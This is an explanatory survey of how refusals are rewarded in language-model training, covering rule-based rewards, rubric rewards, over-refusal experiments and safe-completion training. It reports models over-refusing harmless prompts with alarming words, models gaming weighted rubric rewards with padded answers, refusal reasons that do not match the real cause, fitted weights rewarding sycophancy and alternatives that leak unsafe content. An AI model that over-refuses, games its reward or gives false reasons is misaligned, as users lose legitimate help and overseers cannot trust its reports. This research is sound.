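A developer can score a reply by comparing it with a reference answer, using a checklist, or asking a grader for one overall score. Reference answers work best where there is a correct answer, so they suit the explanation for a refusal better than the alternative offered.

Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, took the reference approach furthest by replacing the grader with a simple rule. Their models receive an image and a description of an object, and must either draw a box around the object or reply that it isn't there. Each description of a missing object is a true description with one detail changed, so "the dog in front of the woman" might become "the dog behind the woman". The researchers therefore know both the wrong detail and the right one.

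The training method, RC-GRPO, has two stages. The first teaches the model to refuse when the described object is missing. A correct refusal or an accurate box scores 1, a poor box scores 0, and refusing when the object is present scores −1. If none of the sampled responses to a description of a missing object is a refusal, the method forces one so that GRPO can compare it with the other responses. It also halves the updates from these examples, because saying that nothing is there is much easier than drawing an accurate box.

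The second stage scores the explanation. A correct refusal now earns only 0.2. Mentioning the wrong detail adds 0.5 and mentioning the right detail adds 0.3, for a total of 1. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images:

| Version | Objects located correctly | Missing objects refused correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| First stage without halved updates | 60.9% | 74.5% |
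| First stage | 69.0% | 59.5% |
| Both stages | 69.6% | 61.1% |

Both figures rose slightly after the second stage. That stage also included 500 more training steps and a more detailed reward for inaccurate boxes, so the explanation reward may not have caused the gain. Human ratings of the explanations are better evidence. Raters gave the explanations 3.71 out of 5 for faithfulness to the image and 3.79 for logic, compared with 2.90 and 2.71 for a model trained only on examples.

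The rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it only checks whether two phrases appear. If the dog is in front of the woman, an explanation that it is "behind the woman, not in front of her" still gets full marks because it contains both phrases. The ratings suggest that the model had not simply learned to exploit this, but a developer using only the rule would not notice if it had.

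For a safety refusal, the reference explanation could be the rule that the prompt breaks. If a student asks for cracked software, the grader would give credit to any reply that cites piracy as the reason for refusing, in any wording. A reference works less well for the alternative. If the reference is "suggest a free image editor", a model that tells the student how to borrow a licensed computer from the university may lose points for an equally good idea.

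The Alibaba team used a checklist for this reason, or at least with this effect. Its grader first guesses who the user is and what they need, then gives −1, 0 or +1 for each of five qualities. The total, which runs from −5 to 5, becomes a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. The first column of scores below is the paper's own assessment of a bare refusal of the Photoshop request. The second applies the same checklist to an imagined reply that declines politely, gives the reason and explains how to start with a free editor:

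| Item | Bare refusal | Refusal with a usable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0 | +1 |
| Willingness to help | −1 | +1 |
| Task completion | −1 | 0 |
| Logical coherence | 0 | +1 |
| Information richness | −1 | +1 |
| Satisfaction score | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The checklist makes it easy to see why one reply beats the other. But the bare refusal loses points on three of the five items for much the same reason, that it offers no help. No item checks whether the stated reason for refusing is the true one under the policy. A reply that gave the student a false reason and a good alternative might still score 0.9.

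Giving each reply an overall score avoids having to choose checklist items in advance. Yuan and colleagues used a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4 in safe-completion training, and Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate replies from −3 to 3. A grader using such a scale can reward a good alternative that nobody anticipated, but a single score doesn't show which quality has improved. It therefore makes sense to check the reason against the policy and the alternative against a checklist, and to use overall scores to find good replies that are rated too low on those checks.

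### Training with the Oyster-I score

The Alibaba team combined its satisfaction score with a separate safety rating. A grader looks up the guidelines for the kind of risk, considers the user's likely intent, and rates the reply as safe (1), partly safe (0.5) or unsafe (0). The Constructive Score is satisfaction minus twice the risk. If risk is 1 minus the safety rating, a partly safe reply can score no more than 0, even if the user is completely satisfied. A bare refusal scores higher, at 0.2, and a safe refusal with a good alternative scores higher than both.

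To produce training examples, the team had a model write a reply from a list of explicit strategies, such as keeping an empathetic tone. The model then revised the reply repeatedly, alternating between making it safer and making it more satisfying. When making it more satisfying, the model could not change any safety strategy. In one example, a food manufacturer asked what to add to products to keep customers coming back. The first reply recommended engineered mixtures of sugar, salt and fat, the second refused, and the third suggested ways to improve flavour and texture and to be open about ingredients. The team formed preference pairs by ranking the versions on the Constructive Score, with ties going to the later version.

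The resulting model, Oyster-I, scored 0.5627 on a test of 383 queries, close to GPT-5's 0.6075. Oyster-I gave safe replies to 93.94% of the high-risk queries, compared with 79.00% for GPT-5. GPT-5's higher overall score must therefore come from more satisfying replies, safer replies to milder queries, or both.

The test used the same Constructive Score that had ranked the training pairs, which gave Oyster-I an advantage over models trained on other scores. Any fault in the checklist would have affected both training and testing. The results show that the method can teach a model to do well on this score, but not how many users would find the alternatives useful or whether fewer would turn to less restricted services. The team's main argument against bare refusals is that they lead users to such services.

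The satisfaction score applies to every reply, which avoids one problem with bonuses for good refusals. A helpful answer to a harmless question can score the full 1 point, whereas a refusal should lose points for not completing the task. But a courteous, informative refusal could still score 0.8 if it failed only on task completion. The penalty for refusing a harmless request would then be 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a bare refusal.

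### Training on the refusal sentence and the reason separately

Besides affecting the reward, the form of a refusal can affect how a model decides what to refuse. The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* separated the stock refusal sentence from the reason that follows it. The researchers trained four base models, which had no previous training in following instructions, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. They rewrote the refusals in several ways and kept the requests the same. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that contain alarming words:

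| Refusals in the training data | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Generic reason | 3% and 2% | 66% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

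Adding a reason after the refusal sentence did not reduce over-refusal, and the model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts than with the sentence alone. Removing the sentence greatly reduced over-refusal, as did naming the requested action in the reason. The second result is another argument for scoring specific reasons above generic ones. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern.

Repetition seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers began each reason with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless prompts in the two sets, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. Using 15 differently worded refusal sentences instead of one raised the share answered from 39% and 41% to 55% on both sets. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and the model appears to associate it with whatever alarming words the harmful requests share.

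The researchers tested this by adding the refusal sentence only where a harmful request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%. Its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. But it answered fewer questions about money whichever word the researchers chose, so the word does not account for the whole effect.

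Training on reasons alone made the model slightly less safe on direct requests. On one set, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 6%. On four tests that included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the reason-only version of Llama answered an average of 20% of the harmful prompts, and the version with both parts answered 21%.

Leaving out the refusal sentence makes a reply less open. When the researchers asked how to blow up a house, the reason-only model replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help with problems at home, but it never said that it was declining. Putting the refusal sentence after the reason is a possible compromise, since it keeps an explicit refusal and about two-thirds of the improvement on each set of harmless prompts.

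All of these models learned by imitating examples, so the experiments don't show that a reward for reasons would have the same effect. They do suggest that a grader shouldn't identify refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". That would reward the model for using the same opening every time, which is the habit that caused the problem in these experiments. The grader should judge whether the reply declines the request, whatever words it begins with.

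### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A model can learn to write convincing reasons without using them to decide what to refuse. In the same study, a model trained on refusal sentences and reasons was asked how to blow up a balloon. It declined to explain anything that "could potentially cause harm or damage", but the phrase "blow up" more likely caused the refusal.

The researchers also examined which words in a prompt most affected the start of the model's reply. They checked 79 harmless prompts by hand. For the model trained on both parts, the most influential words were merely alarming in 61% of cases and conveyed the real meaning of the request in 9%. For the reason-only model, they conveyed the meaning in 99%. This method gives only indirect evidence of how a model makes decisions, but the difference is very large.

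One reply to this objection is that a reason can be useful even if it did not cause the refusal. If a student asks for cracked software and the model declines, citing piracy, the student knows which rule applies and can look for a legal route. A grader that compares the reason with the policy checks whether the refusal is justified, which is worth knowing whatever caused the refusal.

However, that reply works only for correct refusals. If the model refused because of the word "crack", it may also refuse to help someone fill a crack in a wall, and checking the original reply won't reveal the problem. The developer needs a second prompt that keeps the alarming wording but removes the fact that the reason depends on. A model that really refuses because of piracy should answer a question about a free trial offered by Adobe. The developer could reward the explanation only if the model answers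 the harmless version, though this would require matched prompts for every rule in the policy.

Another approach is to train the model to reason explicitly about the safety of a request before responding, as *Safety is Not Only About Refusal* describes. A grader could then compare that reasoning with the explanation the user receives and penalise any mismatch, such as reasoning about one rule but citing another. The matched prompts would still be necessary, because the written reasoning may also be a rationalisation, which this comparison would not detect.

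### Whether reasons and alternatives give away restricted content

A model that offers more help when it refuses also has more chances to reveal something it should withhold. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when a model offers alternatives. The paper's method changes a model's behaviour without training it, by adding to its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes).

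The method uses two directions in those activations. The researchers found the first by averaging the activations on harmful prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average on harmful prompts that it answered. For the second, they had the model write both brief refusals and refusals with a reason and a safe alternative. They took the difference between the activations for the two kinds and removed any overlap with the first direction.

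When the model's activations already lean towards refusal, ALTSTEER adds both directions. The push towards refusal is strongest at the start of the reply and gradually fades, while the push towards an alternative grows. GPT-4o graded the replies to four sets of harmful prompts:

| Model | Replies with an alternative | Of those, unsafe | Replies with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
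| Llama 3.1 8B, alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

For Llama, safe alternatives became almost three times as common, but the share of all replies with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. Beginning with a firm refusal limited the problem, since the alternative direction alone produced more unsafe alternatives and fewer safe ones. Qwen already offered alternatives in most of its refusals, so it had little room to improve, and it became slightly less safe.

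Whether Llama's gain justifies its unsafe replies depends on what they revealed, but the unsafe share counts a hint about shoplifting the same as a working step in a weapon recipe. The grader also checked only whether the replies offered a safe alternative, not how well it served the user.

A stricter safety control can reduce the leakage but may bring back over-refusal. Kwon and colleagues compared their method, ALTSTEER, with SafeSwitch, which monitors a model's internal state and steers the model towards refusal when it detects a risk. With SafeSwitch, Qwen gave safe alternatives in 90.5% of its replies, and only 3.7% of its alternatives were unsafe. But the share of harmless but alarming prompts that it answered fell from 96.8% to 74.4%, whereas with ALTSTEER it was 95.2%.

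Explanations for refusals can also reveal harmful information, particularly if the reward favours detail. Yang and colleagues gave 0.3 points for stating the correct detail, which is harmless when the question is whether a dog is in front of a woman. If a user describes a faulty method for making an explosive, an equivalent reward would give the model points for correcting it. A developer who adapts such a reward to safety should give credit for naming the rule or the kind of harm, but none for identifying what is wrong with the method.

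These risks are a reason to grade the whole finished reply for safety, including its explanation and the alternative it offers. A grader that only records whether the model refused will approve a reply that declines in its first sentence and gives the requested instructions in its third. It will also approve a refusal that names piracy sites in a warning to avoid them.

Alternatives also differ in how close they are to the restricted content. A free image editor achieves the student's goal without cracked software. For the pyrotechnics question, a list of specifications to request from the manufacturer is further from the withheld figures than a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers, though the template may be more useful to a professional. The developer can prefer the more distant alternative when the possible harm is severe. Some requests, such as one for help with hurting a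 named person, may have no legitimate goal to serve, so a short refusal with a reason should be able to earn full marks.

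## Adding weighted rules to a helpfulness reward

A checklist for refusals produces several scores, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply. The simplest way to get one is to weight each item's score and add them up. A developer who already has a reward model for helpfulness can add this weighted sum to that model's score. The reward model then scores the quality of ordinary answers, and the rules cover which requests to refuse and how.

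DeepMind built an early version for Sparrow, a chatbot that looked up information to answer questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the researchers wrote 23 rules for good dialogue and asked people about each rule separately. The researchers trained one reward model on which replies people preferred and another on whether replies broke the rules, then added the preference score to the average rule score. Before adding them, they rescaled each score by its running mean and standard deviation so that neither would dominate just because its numbers were larger. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

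Sparrow's rules needed people to label more than 14,000 conversations. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI kept separate rules but had a language model check replies against them, and labelled only 518 replies by hand. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used this method since launching GPT-4.

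### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

The content policy in these experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A second set of rules, the behaviour policy, assigns each category of request to one of three target responses:

| Target response | Example of a request | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write a malware program | Apologise briefly, say that it can't help, and stop |
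| Soft refusal | A user expresses a wish to self-harm | Acknowledge the user's feelings, gently encourage them to seek help, and give no methods |
| Comply | Summarise a news article about a crime | Answer as fully as possible |

The third category deliberately includes requests close to the boundary, such as classifying a piece of hateful text. The rules for these requests penalise refusal, so training covers both requests the model should refuse and similar ones it should answer.

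The researchers then broke the policy down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "responds with unsafe content". They had found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy.

A grader reads the prompt, the reply and a few examples, and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probabilities it assigns to "yes" are the features that the reward adds up, so a reply with a half-hearted apology might get 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. Mu and colleagues used a helpful-only model (one trained without safety data) as the grader because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

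Five further features classify the whole reply as ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical or disallowed. The researchers calculated each one by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then scaled the five results to add up to 1. Suppose an ideal hard refusal needs an apology, a statement that the model can't help and no additional content, and the grader gives these probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8. The ideal class then gets 0.68 before scaling. If the reply had no apology, the product would be close to zero. The final reward is a sum, but some of the features in it therefore require several propositions to be true together.

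### Fitting the weights to a ranking

The total reward for a reply *c* to a prompt *p* is the helpful-only reward model's score plus a weighted sum of the *N* features:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Each φ is a feature and each *w* is its weight. There are 20 features when the target response is a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for compliance.

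To find the weights, the researchers needed replies whose correct order they already knew. They prompted a helpful-only model to write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one reply containing the forbidden content. The behaviour policy determined the order, so nobody had to rank the replies by hand. The researchers also trained the chatbot to imitate the perfect replies before reinforcement learning.

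The fitting procedure looks at every pair in which one reply, *a*, should rank above another, *b*, and minimises the average hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Below that margin, the loss grows as the lead shrinks, and it is larger still when the worse reply scores higher.

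Here is a small invented example with three replies to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and only two features:

| Reply | Helpful-only score | Judgemental | Disallowed | Total after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Working instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

Without any rules, the instructions have the highest score and the best refusal has the lowest. The losses for the three pairs are 1.3, 2.5 and 2.2, which average 2.0. A weight of −1.3 on the judgemental feature and −3.5 on the disallowed feature puts the replies in the right order, one point apart, and reduces the loss to zero. Larger penalties would also give zero loss, but the procedure mildly favours small weights. OpenAI explains that the rules should enforce the safety preferences without changing the final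 score more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. A developer can also test the fitted weights before training the chatbot by counting how often a worse reply outranks the ideal one on prompts set aside for testing. With the best grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. The helpful-only reward model alone did not separate perfect refusals from bad ones or from forbidden content.

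### Results

Mu and colleagues trained three large chatbots with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added human safety data, in which experienced annotators had rated four replies to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The team had to correct this data after an earlier version of the model refused everything. The third chatbot used the rules. Researchers on the team then judged replies without knowing which model had produced them. Automatic graders scored replies to two public sets of prompts: unsafe requests selected from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words.

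| Model | Not unsafe (human evaluation) | Not over-refusing (human evaluation) | Not unsafe (WildChat) | Not over-refusing (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The rule-based model was slightly less safe than the model trained on human data but refused far fewer harmless requests. The three models performed about equally well on tests of general ability, scoring 74.4% to 75.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

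The human evaluation makes all three models look safer than they were on harmful requests. It included 283 requests that the model should answer and only 70 that it should refuse. The safety percentages and their margins of error fit a total of about 330 replies, so they must include many replies to harmless requests, where unsafe content is unlikely. If so, the rule-based model gave about nine unsafe replies. If all nine were answers to the 70 harmful requests, it failed on 13% of them. WildChat gives a better idea of the gain. There, the rules reduced unsafe replies from 31% to 4%. The grader for that figure used the same propositions as the training reward, but the rate also fell, from 14% to 5%, when measured with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

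The paper's headline measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two human-evaluation percentages. It was 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpful-only and 91.7 for human data. F1 gives unsafe compliance and over-refusal equal weight. If a developer considers a point of unsafe compliance more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal, the model trained on human data is the best choice. The rules gave a better balance for many uses, but which model is best depends on the penalties the developer would choose for each error.

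### What moves the balance

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained smaller models with about 0.5% of the large model's compute. The appendix table that lists the results appears to have the headings for safety and over-refusal the wrong way round. As printed, the model trained on human data would be the least safe of the main three and refuse the fewest harmless requests. That contradicts both the text and the results for the large models, in which it was the safest and refused the most. With the headings swapped, the results are:

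| Version | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data, cut to 518 replies | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules with small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules with hand-set weights ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
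| Fitted rules, no examples to imitate | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Examples to imitate, no rules in the reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% |

The hand-set weights applied only to the five classes, from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for a disallowed one. They made the model safer than the fitted weights did, but it also refused more harmless requests. Multiplying them by ten increased both effects and raised the share of ideally styled refusals from almost none to two-thirds. The original weights were apparently large enough to discourage unsafe answers but too small to outweigh the reward model's scoring of refusal style.

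Fitting the weights therefore gave a better balance in this experiment. A developer who cares most about safety might still choose the larger hand-set weights, which made the model almost as safe as human data did, with about half as many needless refusals.

Part of the gain came from imitating the perfect replies. Training on them without any rules in the reward made the model about four points safer than the helpful-only model. Using the rules without those examples made the model safe but more likely to refuse, so the full method needed both the rules and the examples.

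The 518 human labels were more effective in the rule-based method because the researchers used them only to adjust the grader's prompts. When they trained a reward model on human safety data cut to the same size, the chatbot refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. This comparison is rough because annotators labelled the safety data, while the researchers labelled the 518 replies themselves.

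Grader quality mainly affected over-refusal. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest 44%. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on requests the model should answer, but in only 5% on requests that called for a hard refusal. Chatbots trained with weaker graders were about equally safe but refused more harmless requests. A developer who checked only for unsafe answers could easily miss that the grader was inadequate.

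The mix of training prompts changes the balance even when the weights stay the same. Using more hard-refusal prompts relative to prompts the model should answer made the model safer but increased over-refusal. Increasing the overall share of safety prompts had a similar but weaker effect on over-refusal and improved refusal style most. Soft refusals were initially weak because the training set had only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as prompts to answer. Making the two numbers roughly equal by adding soft-refusal prompts improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other measures.

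The rules also reduced over-refusal when added to reward models that were already too cautious. With the reward model trained on human safety data, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, but the share of replies without unsafe content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 80.1% to 90.8%, and the share of replies without unsafe content rose from 96.8% to 97.9%. The rows for the outdated data match the paper's text only if the table's headings are read as printed, so the error in the table does not seem to affect every row.

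### Where a weighted sum breaks down

The fitted weights guarantee the right order only for replies like those used in the fitting. In the wifi example, the instructions lose 3.5 points for being disallowed. If the chatbot learns to write more thorough instructions and the reward model gives them 5 points, their total is 1.5, which beats the perfect refusal's 0.5. Any instructions with a helpfulness score above 4 would beat that refusal. This can happen because a high score on one term of a sum can offset a low score on another, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot toward replies with high totals.

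The weights also depend on the scale of the underlying reward model's scores. Suppose the developer replaces that model with one that ranks replies identically but spreads its scores three times as widely. With the old weights, the perfect refusal now gets 1.5, the scolding refusal 1.1 and the instructions 2.5. The instructions score highest because the penalty of 3.5 is now smaller relative to the spread of scores. The developer has to refit the weights for each new reward model, though this is quick.

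A plain average is just as sensitive to scale. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score of a helpfulness reward model with GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the reply refuses. Even with equal weights, the score that varies more between replies to the same prompt has more influence on training, unless the developer rescales the scores as DeepMind did for Sparrow.

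A more obvious limitation of using OpenAI's rules to train good refusals is that they reward brevity. An ideal hard refusal must contain no additional content, and mentioning a policy or law counts against it. Under these rules, the student who asks for cracked software would get "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request", while a reply that cited piracy and suggested a free image editor would score lower. In one of the paper's examples, a model declines to explain how to build a bomb and offers help with safer questions, and the researchers label the reply a bad, judgemental refusal. Soft refusals must encourage the user to seek help, but the rules favour replies that don't provide specific resources or suggest solutions.

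Rules like these may help explain why 92% of GPT-4o's refusals in Li and colleagues' study were bare. The link is uncertain because Mu and colleagues describe their policy as a simplified example, and OpenAI may have used different rules for GPT-4o.

The method allows a developer to add propositions such as "names the rule that the request breaks" or "offers an alternative that the user could act on". Because each type of target response has its own weights, these propositions would add to the reward only on prompts that call for refusal, so a well-explained refusal of a harmless request would earn no bonus. This protection depends on labeling the prompts correctly, because a harmless prompt mislabeled as one to refuse would train the model to refuse it politely, give a reason and suggest something else. In these experiments, an automatic system labeled the prompts, and people agreed with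 85% of its compliance labels, 90% of its hard-refusal labels and 96% of its soft-refusal labels.

### How later work sets the weights

Since 2025, researchers have extended weighted rules to tasks such as medical advice and science, calling them rubric rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of criteria instead of using one list for every prompt of the same type. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. This keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with five criteria and one with twenty. The list for the cracked-software request could include a criterion for whether the reply suggests a way to finish the images in time.

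The same work also tried leaving the weighting to the judge, which reads all the criteria and gives one overall score, so the developer doesn't have to choose numbers. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to act safely, keeps fixed numerical weights so that the reward stays reproducible. The researchers chose these weights through experiments, separately for each type of task, much as OpenAI fits separate weights for each target response.

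Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, went furthest in making the weights adjustable. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, covering faults such as overstating certainty and giving overly harsh feedback. They selected 89 that varied enough to be useful in their experiments, and fitted the weights to rankings produced by the model they were about to train. Then they changed individual weights by hand, used each new reward to pick the best reply from a fixed set of candidates, and trained the model to imitate the chosen replies.

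Increasing the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful but also more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request that were absent from training. Adjusting the weight lets a developer choose a point on the trade-off without collecting new human judgements, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The test was almost certain to show this trade-off, because the researchers had selected prompts for which people judged the more helpful of two replies to be less safe.

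Gaebler and colleagues also show why a developer should inspect fitted weights. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them, yet the weights fitted to one model's rankings rewarded it. Those rankings reflected the model's own preferences, including its faults, whereas OpenAI's method takes the order of replies directly from the policy. The researchers could see the error and reverse it, and a penalty on sycophancy then greatly reduced it in all three trained models. A version of the fitting that never gives a desirable behaviour a negative weight or an undesirable one a positive weight gave similar results. The models only imitated replies from a fixed set, so the experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would exploit the same weights.

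Even carefully chosen weights may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that two criteria with equal weights can contribute very different amounts if the judge separates good and bad replies more sharply on one of them. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to replies that decline a harmful request and 0.1 to those that don't, but gives useful alternatives 0.6 and useless ones 0.4. With equal weights, declining raises the reward four times as much as offering a useful alternative, because the gaps in score are 0.8 and 0.2. A refusal reward could easily have this problem, since judging an alternative is harder than spotting a refusal.

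Other methods estimate how informative each criterion is. *RAR^2* (2026) separates stable differences between replies from random variation in the judge's scores for the same reply, and uses the result to estimate how reliable each criterion is. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a statistical model from educational testing, where some exam questions distinguish strong students from weak ones better than others. They treat the pattern of criteria that a reply meets as evidence of its overall quality, instead of adding up assigned points. Their method improved scores over ordinary GRPO training by an average of 1.7 points on four sets of tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and scientific criteria.

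That approach assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. Safety and task completion measure different qualities when a request is harmful, and a reply that does better on one usually does worse on the other. A developer could use the model within a group of related criteria, such as those for a good explanation, but would still need another way to balance the groups.

Even with better measurement, a model can make up for failing one criterion by scoring well on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen3 4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria. The score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score on doctors' separate criteria for whether a reply makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained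 model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the reply not bury the advice to seek care.

The paper attributes this to the points assigned to each criterion. A reminder to drink water adds as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and is much easier to write. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and confirmed that the incentive existed before any training. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

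They then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter replies | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if the reply meets all of it | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a fault that cancels it | 36.8 |
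| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 |

Changing how the criteria combined recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more, while changing their weights did not help. All the trained models remained well below the original on this measure. The reward still adds up the groups of criteria, so a reply can make up for failing one group by passing others. The damage also depended on the task, since the same kind of weighted sum improved creative and other writing.

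None of these experiments concerned refusals, but the checklist for the cracked-software request has the same weakness. It lists eight qualities, so with equal weights, a reply that names three piracy sites but does everything else well would earn seven-eighths of the reward. The developer could prevent this by giving safety more weight than the other seven qualities combined. This works for a checklist because each item has a maximum score. It might not work if the total includes a reward model's score with no upper limit, as in OpenAI's method.

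Grouping helps with the parts of a refusal that depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises ordinary sums for treating each criterion as independent, and adjusts the scores using a map of which criteria depend on which. For the checklist, a developer can get much the same result by multiplying the scores within each pair. A reason that scores zero for truth then gets no credit for clarity, and an alternative that scores zero for safety gets no credit for relevance.

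## Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In a weighted sum, an unsafe reply can still score well if it is very helpful. Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because a reply that scores zero for safety earns zero overall. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in a method it calls safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues, who developed the method, present it as the next step after the rule-based rewards that OpenAI built for GPT-4. They also had the graders judge whether the reply was safe instead of whether the model was right to refuse.

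### From judging the request to judging the reply

OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse outright if a request sought advice on wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did, and to answer in full otherwise. Training therefore taught models such as o3 to look for signs of bad intent in the wording. The dry, technical version of the pyrotechnics question contained no such signs, so o3 supplied every figure.

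Under the newer policy, the test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, which Yuan and colleagues call meaningful facilitation. Procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for committing the act can all count, but general information usually doesn't. If a user asks which strategies work best for car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but no working instructions.

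Grading the reply suits dual-use requests because a developer can read a reply but can't see what the user intends. The grading is still uncertain because someone has to decide how much detail makes a crime easier, but the reply gives the grader the relevant evidence.

The change makes replies less useful to legitimate users. A professional who stages firework displays now gets the same reply as somebody building a bomb, without the figures that o3 would have provided. Whether GPT-5's reply counts as over-refusal depends on the content policy, which OpenAI rewrote at about the same time as it changed the training method.

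Stated intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a particular building, the model should politely decline, even if they ask only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

### Three kinds of reply to imitate

Safe-completion training has a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. The supervised stage comes from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about its policies before replying. It works as follows:

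1. The developers attach the relevant part of the content policy to a prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a reply.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, discards examples with unsafe replies.
4. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the reply.

The final prompt omits the policy, so the new model has to learn the policy's contents and recall them. The instruction in the first step of deliberative alignment was to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues replaced it with a choice of three responses. The model answers directly if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, meaning general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help with any part of the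 request, it refuses, with a brief reason and a constructive alternative.

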